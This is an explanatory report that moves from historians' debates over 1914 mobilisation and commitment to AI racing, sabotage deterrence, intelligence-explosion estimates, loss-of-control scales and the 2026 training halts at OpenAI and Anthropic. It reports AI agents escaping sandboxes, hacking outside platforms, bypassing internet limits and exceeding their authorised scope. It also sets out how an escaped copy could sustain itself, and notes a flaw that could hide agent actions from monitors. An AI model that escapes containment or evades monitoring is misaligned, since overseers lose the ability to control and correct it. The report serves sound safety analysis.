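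That afternoon the German ambassador in London telegraphed that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack the French. The Kaiser told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that the result would be "a disorganized mob of armed men with no arrangements for supply". The Kaiser still halted the advance into Luxembourg for several hours, but a few soldiers had already crossed the border. Late that evening London made clear that there was no such offer, and the Kaiser let Moltke go ahead.

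Moltke probably overstated the difficulty of moving the army east. His staff had kept a plan for a mainly eastern campaign up to date until 1913, and many historians think the army could have adapted. An improvised move would still have caused weeks of disorder and left the French frontier weakly defended. Keeping the army in the west without attacking would have been less disruptive, but Germany would then have lost its chance to surprise Liège, and with it the quick victory that its western plan depended on.

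Both emperors stopped an order within hours of giving it. Until the armies fought, leaders could still turn back, but they judged the military risk and political humiliation of doing so to be worse than the consequences of going on.

### Did the timetables force the war?

In *War by Timetable* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the First World War on railway schedules. In his account, the governments meant their mobilisations as threats, but the schedules turned them into a general war. This explains why leaders had hours to decide instead of weeks, and why a quarrel over Serbia led to an invasion of Belgium, but not why anyone had drawn up such schedules.

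Van Evera traces them to a "cult of the offensive", a belief across Europe that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. The French general Ferdinand Foch even argued that faster-firing guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute, the difference is 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch ignored that the defenders are in trenches while the attackers are crossing open ground.

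If attackers usually win, a small head start can decide a war. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his cabinet that France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Governments detected most secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so Van Evera puts the greatest possible head start at about two to four days. By Joffre's figures, a delay of that length would have lost France 20 to 48 miles. If leaders had expected defenders to hold their ground, they could have accepted a delay of a few days, and German planners could have mobilised without attacking Belgium.

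Van Evera gives less weight to Russia's inflexible plans than Taylor's argument requires. Germany seems to have decided to attack after learning of Russia's partial mobilisation but before learning of its general mobilisation. If so, a more flexible Russian timetable would not have prevented the war.

There is also evidence against the cult of the offensive as an explanation. In 1905 Moltke predicted that a war against France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle", and some of his own staff's studies concluded that the army could not encircle the French. He wanted war in 1914 because he expected Germany's position to get worse. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% over four years, and Moltke thought Germany could still match its enemies then but perhaps not two or three years later. This supports Van Evera's account of preventive war better than his account of general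 confidence in a quick victory.

Marc Trachtenberg challenged the idea that the war began by accident in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990–91). He argued that political leaders understood that general mobilisation would lead to war, and that the Russians ordered it because they had come to think war was unavoidable. The generals pressed for it, but they did not take the decision away from the politicians.

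Trachtenberg developed the argument in an essay for a scholarly forum, *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). The Russians tried to hide their early preparations, which suggests that they knew Germany might respond. Bethmann had assumed that Russia was bluffing. When he learned on 29 July that it had mobilised against Austria-Hungary, he changed course, and at about 3 am the next day he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilisation then cut the diplomacy short. But he points out that the governments had only negotiated seriously because of the danger created by earlier military measures.

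Two other contributors to the forum by Jervis and colleagues think this spreads the responsibility too widely. Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, so the exact order of the mobilisations matters little. Stephen Schuker adds that although French and Russian officers also talked of fighting sooner rather than later, such people had real power over policy only in Germany.

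Trachtenberg better explains why leaders issued the orders. Bethmann himself had said that Germany would have to strike immediately if Russia mobilised, so he can't have thought mobilisation was harmless. But a leader who knows that an order means war may still be wrong about how many days remain to withdraw it. The timetables shortened that period, and Bethmann didn't know how short it was because the German plan to attack Liège had been kept secret from him.

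### Giving up options on purpose

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that losing the ability to turn back can be an advantage as well as a disadvantage, because someone who can't retreat may force a rival to retreat instead.

Suppose one state is considering occupying a border province. It gains 5 if the defender gives way and loses 20 if there is a war. The defender loses 5 by giving way and 20 by fighting, so its threat to fight is hard to believe. If the defender stations troops in the province and destroys the bridges behind them, those troops will have to fight, and the other state does better to stay out. The defender has improved its position by removing its best response to an invasion, which was to give way.

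A threat of war can deter an attacker even if war isn't certain to follow. If the attacker gains 5 without a war and loses 20 with one, and the chance of war is p, its expected gain is 5 × (1 − p) − 20 × p, which is negative once p exceeds 20%. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It fits Trachtenberg's account of 1914, in which mobilisation put pressure on other governments because it might get out of hand.

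A commitment influences a rival only if the rival learns of it before making its own. The plan to seize Liège reduced Germany's options, but because it was secret, it could not persuade Russia to hold back. Commitments also fail when both sides make them at once. If the attacker's troops are already on the way and can't turn round when the defender blows up the bridges, both states lose 20.

Companies can use equipment in the same way. Potential competitors may stay out of a market if they know that a firm will keep its data centres running even when prices fall, because the costs are already sunk. A contract that the firm can't cancel has a similar effect. Huge public orders for AI computing could in theory discourage rivals from building, but there is little sign that they have. Several companies have kept making enormous commitments at the same time, which looks more like the case where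 both sides commit at once.

### When leaders feel they have decided

A commitment can also change the judgement of the people who make it. *The Rubicon Theory of War* (Johnson and Tierney, 2011) argues that people compare options fairly openly before a decision, but focus on carrying it out once they feel they have decided. They then become less open to other views, read new information as support for their plan and overestimate their control over events. In international politics, Johnson and Tierney argue, the resulting overconfidence narrows the range of bargains leaders will consider and encourages overambitious war plans.

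The Rubicon effect can begin before there are any results, and before anyone signs a contract or moves a soldier. This differs from the escalation that Staw found among business students, which followed bad results.

The German record gives the theory some support. In May 1914 Moltke told his Austrian counterpart that Germany did not have superiority over the French. During the July crisis the Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to beat France within four weeks. The statements come from different people speaking to different audiences, so they are weak evidence of a change of mind. The effect also had limits. Bethmann had supported Austria-Hungary's hard line for weeks but tried to reverse it overnight when he learned that Russia was serious.

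The theory rests on psychological research into ordinary decisions, so it could apply to company boards too. Directors who have approved a large data centre might judge demand forecasts or worrying safety test results more favourably than they would have before approving it. International Security's *Crossing the Rubicon*, a policy brief on the theory, advises leaders to anticipate the bias because they are unlikely to notice it at the time. Before approving a project, a board could write down which results would make it stop, then ask people who took no part in the decision to assess the results.

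### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies book most of their computing capacity long before they know what their rivals will release. A company that delays its order may find that others have bought the chips, just as a general who delayed mobilisation might find the enemy already at the frontier.

But a chip order obliges a company only to pay, not to train a more dangerous model, whereas Germany's mobilisation plan included the attack on Liège. The company also has far longer to think. The German government issued its first mobilisation order 75 minutes after receiving confirmation of the Russian one, while a company that orders chips a year ahead can follow its rivals' progress for months before deciding how to use them.

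Beliefs about the advantage of being first offer a stronger parallel. If the first developer of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, could permanently dominate everyone else, a lead of a few weeks might decide the outcome. Governments would then have the same reasons to hurry and to hide their plans that generals had in 1914. If followers can catch up within months, as developers of open-weight models have done so far, a short delay matters much less. That record is weak evidence about superintelligence, which nobody has built, and a lead might matter more if AI could speed up its own development.

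A false belief would create the same pressure as a true one. Machine guns and barbed wire already favoured defenders in 1914, but governments acted on the belief that attackers had the advantage. It would therefore be useful to learn how long AI leads last and what those ahead can do with them, even if the findings changed no contracts.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that a decisive lead may be possible and proposes a way to stop states from seeking one. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system, and they might all suffer if it lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the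 project before it was complete.

States could respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and as a last resort they could bomb data centres. If every state expected this, none would make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear attack. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear to one another, build large data centres away from cities and allow more inspection, so that rivals don't attack harmless projects by mistake.

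The strategy requires rivals to recognise when a project has become too dangerous to leave alone, while they can still stop it. Russia's mobilisation was easy to recognise. On the morning it began, the German ambassador took one of the red posters announcing it to the Russian foreign ministry. An AI company makes no such announcement when it finds a better training method, and its data centre may look the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous system.

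The warning also has to come early enough for a rival to act. Suppose a project shows clear signs of danger six months before it succeeds. If a rival needs three months to confirm the signs, two to agree on a response and two to carry it out, the rival will finish a month too late. It could act on weaker signs, but it would then attack many projects that posed no such threat.

Uncertain threats can deter, as defenders of the strategy can point out, but they are weakest against a state that believes it is close to winning everything. In the border example, a 20% chance of war was enough because the attacker stood to gain only 5. If success were worth 100 and sabotage still meant a loss of 20, the chance of sabotage would have to exceed 83% to deter the project. Threatening war would increase the potential loss from going ahead, but a rival might reasonably doubt that anyone would start a war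 with a nuclear power over a data centre.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. An attack can destroy chips, but the researchers may survive with their knowledge and a copy of the model's weights. They can then start again elsewhere. Rivals might have to repeat the attack every few months, against researchers who had learned to hide and disperse their equipment.

The most serious objection is that the strategy could recreate the incentives of 1914. The strategy depends on attack being easier than defence, a condition Van Evera considers very dangerous when leaders believe it holds. A state that expects sabotage has reason to finish its project quickly and in secret, which gives its rivals reason to strike early. The danger would be smaller if a state could still sabotage its attacker's project after losing its own data centres, because striking first would then bring no lasting lead. Cyberattacks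 might make such retaliation possible, but no government could be sure of that in advance.

The proposal is therefore more convincing as a warning that states may attack one another's AI projects than as a plan for keeping them at peace. Governments could make it safer by agreeing on a visible limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, and letting inspectors check that everyone keeps to it. They would have to set the limit low enough to leave time for a response, so it would also stop some harmless training runs.

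## AI systems that improve AI or cannot be shut down

A short lead in AI could become decisive in an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the possibility that software alone could cause one. A company can use a better training method almost immediately, whereas new chip factories and data centres take years to build. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

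An intelligence explosion is the best-defined candidate for a threshold in AI capabilities, because much of the argument depends on whether a single ratio is above or below 1.

### The ratio r

Suppose AI does all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips. If it makes the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy improvements tend to come first, so later ones take more work. The ratio r measures which effect is stronger. It is the number of times the software's effectiveness doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

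Suppose the first doubling of total research effort takes 12 months. The second requires twice as much work, because the total is now twice as large. If r is 1.2, the first doubling makes the software 2 to the power 1.2, or about 2.3, times as effective, so the chips do 2.3 times as much research each month. The second doubling therefore takes 2/2.3 of a year, or about 10.4 months. If r is 0.8, the software becomes only 1.74 times as effective, and the second doubling takes 13.8 months.

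| Round | Research needed | Research per month, r = 1.2 | Time taken | Research per month, r = 0.8 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 10.4 months | 1.7 | 13.8 months |
| 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 9.1 months | 3.0 | 15.8 months |

After three rounds, the software is 12 times as effective in the first case and 5 times as effective in the second. When r is 0.8, AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If r were exactly 1, every round would take 12 months.

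The acceleration can't last forever. If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many rounds would fit into less than eight years, and the software would become infinitely effective. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### Estimates of r

No company has yet handed all its research to AI, so researchers estimate r from years when people did the work. They compare how fast the software improved with how fast the research workforce grew.

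*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest of these estimates. It assumes that AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms, 0.92 divided by 0.86, gives an r of 1.07. This result is sensitive to the efficiency figure. If efficiency had only doubled each year, r would be 0.81, and if it had tripled, r would be 1.28.

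Tadepalli compares this with earlier work by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
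| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The ranges use different confidence levels, but all except one include 1. The exception, for language models, may be too high if much of the progress came from larger training runs. But r may also be higher than estimated, for example because most estimates leave out improvements in post-training.

Tadepalli also doubts that one ratio is enough, because the usual formula implies that enough first-year computing students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions. AI has to become cheaper to run fast enough (the r of 1.07), or a fixed number of AI researchers would be spread over more and more tasks. It also has to take over new kinds of research task fast enough, or the tasks that only people can do would hold up progress.

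Tadepalli calculates the second ratio as 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, of the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The length of these tasks has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If task lengths in AI research follow the same pattern as in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

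This ratio is less reliable than its size suggests because it assumes that a model can do every task below a certain length. Cheaper AI doesn't help with problems it never solves, and according to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that the inputs are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulation is more useful for deciding what to measure. Knowing exactly how fast AI becomes more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

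### A sharp line in the equations

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They use the average of Ho and Whitfill's results, which corresponds to an r of about 1.4, and assume that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. But their figures imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work.

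The table below repeats the calculation on the assumption that twice as many researchers make progress exactly twice as fast.

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 7.6 years | 2 million billion-fold |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 1 million-fold |
| 1.4 | 1.9 years | 3,200-fold |
| 1.9 | 1.2 years | 130-fold |

At Tadepalli's central estimate, software would probably reach its limits before it had improved enough to make progress ten times as fast. A rise in r from just below 1 to just above it would also be very hard to notice. If the first round takes 12 months, the third takes 12.9 months at an r of 0.95 and 11.2 months at 1.05, a difference that an ordinary delay in one training run could hide.

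The equations therefore have a sharp threshold at r = 1, but the practical effects depend on how far r is above it. An r of 1.9 would be dramatic, while an r of 1.07 might never matter. A company whose research is accelerating can also still switch off the chips that do it, though it would have less time to decide. During a six-month safety review, research would advance by half a year's progress at today's pace, but by five years' worth if it ran ten times as fast.

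### Whether experiments would hold it back

Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose thought and experiments matter equally at the start, and the number of researchers rises 1,000-fold while the computing power for experiments stays the same. Research output would not quite double if the elasticity were 0.5, but would rise about 32-fold if it were 1.

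If this value is below 1, research output has a limit that adding AI researchers cannot raise. An intelligence explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers could have started one without AI. Past research gives little reason to expect discoveries to help that much.

The evidence on the elasticity is inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the available data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% of the computing power of the largest run. Better methods let a company get more from both, but the same chips can still run only 100 experiments in place of one large run.

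Researchers may be able to avoid this by learning more from small experiments. They already predict some results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and AI could improve those predictions. Even so, the largest runs can take three months or more, so AI might develop new methods much faster than a company could use them in a finished model. Companies could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training.

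The bottleneck argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts that rely only on the number of AI researchers, but a weaker reason to dismiss an intelligence explosion, because nobody has shown how large a useful experiment must be.

### How much research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, on a scale from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without people. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, up from less than 1% in February. Leading is level 4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but reached level 5 on none of it.

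The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and grouped them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. An outside check would make the result more convincing, since models from the same family may share blind spots.

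The index also measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster. The slowest remaining step can hold up the rest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code that human review has become the main constraint.

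Direct evidence shows that AI is getting better at research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models try to reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test 15 months later. Anthropic also compared AI with its own researchers at choosing what to do next in a project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

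### Is progress feeding on itself yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, judge that the feedback from AI capabilities to AI research is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration. They estimate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to increase research productivity by at least 15%.

They get that figure by multiplying three quantities: the return to research (about 1), a measure of how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms (about 6.5), and the gain in research effort from each extra point on the index. The product exceeds 1 only if the third quantity is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

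The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. To meet the 15% threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

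Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. But the 9% a point is an average over all 16 points, and they expect the true figure to be rising. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% a point, enough to pass the threshold. Their calculation is therefore fair evidence about the whole period but weaker evidence about its last few months.

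Anthropic has also denied that AI doubled its overall rate of progress, which it estimated would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. Its author guesses that overall progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast. If so, a real fourfold gain would come close to doubling overall progress, which is one reason to doubt that the gain is real.

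Capability scores are hard to interpret too. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on Anthropic's figures, the company's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year before Mythos Preview. The rate afterwards was either 1.9 or 4.3 times as high, depending on which earlier model marks the start of the new trend. Because the estimate depends so heavily on a single release, it is too early to call this a lasting acceleration.

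A real acceleration could still be temporary or confined to a few skills. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, making that process ten times as efficient makes training only 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even if that process no longer needed any computing, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations. They also think AI might become much better at tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, well before it transforms the rest of the economy.

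Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report the information that would settle the matter, including how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Outsiders have almost no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share, outsiders can tell little about how important this use is.

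### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies' safety policies now cover the automation of AI research, usually measuring it by the speed of research or by comparison with human staff. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold at the point where AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. The "Critical" threshold is fully automated research. One sign of it would be developing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

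Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly had one threshold for AI that could do a junior researcher's whole job, and a higher one for AI that could fit two years of progress into one. As of early October 2026, neither company appears to have declared that its AI had reached a research-automation threshold.

Thresholds based on observed speed give warning late. A company that waits to confirm several months of fivefold progress will by then have gained well over a year's worth of advances at the 2024 pace. Measuring how much work AI does gives earlier warning, but Anthropic's index shows that AI can lead a large share of the work without making research much faster.

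### Three degrees of losing control

Automated research also makes AI systems harder to supervise. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents worked on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Automated monitors checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Monitors also flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people saw about 50 of them. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to notice problems, and that a system with harmful goals could tamper with its successor.

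The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts situations that people might still reverse as loss of control, whereas the International AI Safety Report requires that there be no clear way to regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, respond by separating three degrees, according to how much harm an event does and how difficult it is to stop:

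- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little to count as a national emergency, and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can still contain it, though perhaps at enormous cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded the authority their operators had given them, but none is known to have caused a permanent loss of control.

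Stix and colleagues state that the boundaries between the degrees are not exact, so their scale is a gradient. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on it using economic damage as a measure of both severity and persistence, which makes the scale less useful for finding a point of no return. A day-long failure of a payment system could cost billions, while a hidden copy of a dangerous model might cause no economic damage for a year and still be impossible to remove. The scale also leaves out the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could be permanent without killing anyone.

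They also argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability, access and permission to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Once that happens, they think something will very likely go wrong eventually. This is persuasive if the danger stays constant, since a 2% risk every year adds up to about 50% over 35 years. But if better safeguards cut that risk by a tenth each year, the total would never exceed about 18%. They advise operators to give a system only the access and permissions its task requires, which makes sense in either case.

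### What a self-sustaining copy would need

An AI system would be much harder to stop if it could keep copies of itself running without its developer's help. It would first have to get its weights out of the developer's computers, unless the weights were already public. It would then need computers to run on. Renting the 16 H100 chips that can hold the largest open-weight models would cost about $23,000 a month, assuming $2 an hour per chip. The system would have to earn or steal that money, or break into other people's machines, and find new machines whenever somebody shut it down.

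An AI system would have to succeed at each step, and its copies would also have to multiply faster than people removed them. Suppose there are 100 copies, and each month they make 20 new ones for every 100. If defenders remove 30 in every 100 each month, the number falls to about 28 after a year. If they remove only 10, it rises to about 310. As with r, the arithmetic has an exact dividing line, but defenders can move it by checking who rents chips or by securing computers better.

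The appearance of the first copy of a system outside the developer's control is a more definite event. As with a published model, the developer could never be certain of having found every copy. This would still not be a point of no return if the copies were few, or not capable enough to keep themselves running.

### Last-resort countermeasures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three ways to fight an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. One is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics below. The others are to shut down the global internet and to deploy a specialised AI against the rogue system.

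All three could fail, and the first two would do enormous damage even if they worked. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also disable power grids and hospitals, and iTiger's *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*, an investors' summary of the study, notes that the explosions could provoke nuclear retaliation. The internet has no central switch, and copies of the AI could keep running inside disconnected data centres. A shutdown that stopped even a tenth of the world's economic activity would cost roughly $30bn a day. A specialised AI might do less damage, but it would have to be powerful enough to defeat the original system and could itself escape control.

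Governments could therefore have a way to stop a rogue system and still be past the point of no return, because using it would do more harm than they could accept. A system that threatened to kill everyone might justify almost any harm, but officials would have to be sure of the threat. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND rehearsed a similar decision. Participants played senior American officials who had to work out how to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

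Stopping a system is far easier while all its copies are on machines that its developer controls. Chan and colleagues suggest testing automated researchers on networks with no outside connection, and agreeing in advance with data-centre operators on how to pause particular work. Somebody would still have to give the order to stop before there was proof of danger, and accept losing revenue and research time if the alarm was false.

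## What happened when AI companies stopped training

In 2026, OpenAI twice halted much of the training of its most capable models after its safeguards failed. Anthropic paused some of its own training in the same period. Both companies were still paying for their chips and had rivals close behind, so these halts are the best evidence so far on whether an AI company can stop training.

### The halts of 2026

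In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. By 20 July, OpenAI had also suspended, and partly restored, staff access to a model that could work on one task for long periods. That model often looked for ways around its sandbox when it met an obstacle.

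OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI considers this some of its riskiest work because it can give a capable model access to tools and networks. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and customer products continued.

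On 7 August OpenAI decided that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and paused parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experiments at the start of September.

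On 20 September, a model in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI permanently ended that run, then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Days later, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding the model back.

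Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

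| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Duration | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models running code or using the internet in research clusters | Work without those tools | Hugging Face breach | Varied; many workloads still paused on 18 August | Stronger isolation for each workload |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Other research and customer products | Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible cyber abilities | Two weeks; exact dates not published | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
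| OpenAI's largest planned run | The run itself | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Same as above | Until 28 August; start date not published | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | ChatGPT and the public programming interface | A model in training reached the internet | 6–11 days, to 1 October | Gap confirmed closed, plus further attack tests |
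| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release | Sales of existing models | Model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Still held back on 18 November | OpenAI's safety standards; no specific test published |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Public products | Claude breached outside organisations | Several weeks for the training environments | No specific test reported |

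The September halt may have been shorter than the 11 days OpenAI gave, a figure quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI counted from 20 September, when it stopped the affected run. It wrote in its 25 September report that it "subsequently decided" to pause everything else, so the wider halt could have lasted as little as six days. A news-agency report carried by NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, which would wrongly make the halt look about a month long.

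### How the September halt ended

Before restarting training, OpenAI set teams of its own AI agents to look for other ways out of the training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the agents escaped from virtual machines, reached the internet by new routes and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the environment to the outside. The agents did not find an easy route that would also have hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitors.

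The halt was useful because OpenAI fixed faults that a more capable model might have exploited later. The company now trains frontier models on a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet.

It is unclear whether the halt was long enough. OpenAI alone judged that its protections were sufficient, and it accepts that future models may find other gaps, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). In a separate pilot review, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*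 (2026).

The September incident also tested how quickly people could stop a single training run. Monitoring flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In August OpenAI had said that staff should respond to its most serious alerts by pausing the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was one of those alerts, staff took about five times that long. The model did little harm in that time, but a model able to copy its own weights elsewhere might have done so within minutes.

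### What stopping cost

OpenAI says its security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not published an amount. Neither company has disclosed how much revenue it lost, if any.

The delay to Astra is also hard to measure because OpenAI never published the original release date. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after pausing parts of the work. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI had built Astra with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. GPT-6.1 Astra missed its planned October release, and as of mid-November OpenAI had not announced a new date.

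Anthropic's contracts give a rough idea of the cost of idle chips. The company owes suppliers $70.7bn over a year, and about two-thirds of its computing has gone to training, research and internal use. Stopping all of that work for 11 days would waste about $1.4bn of computing. OpenAI's halt probably wasted a smaller share of its computing, because it used some of that computing to attack its own defences.

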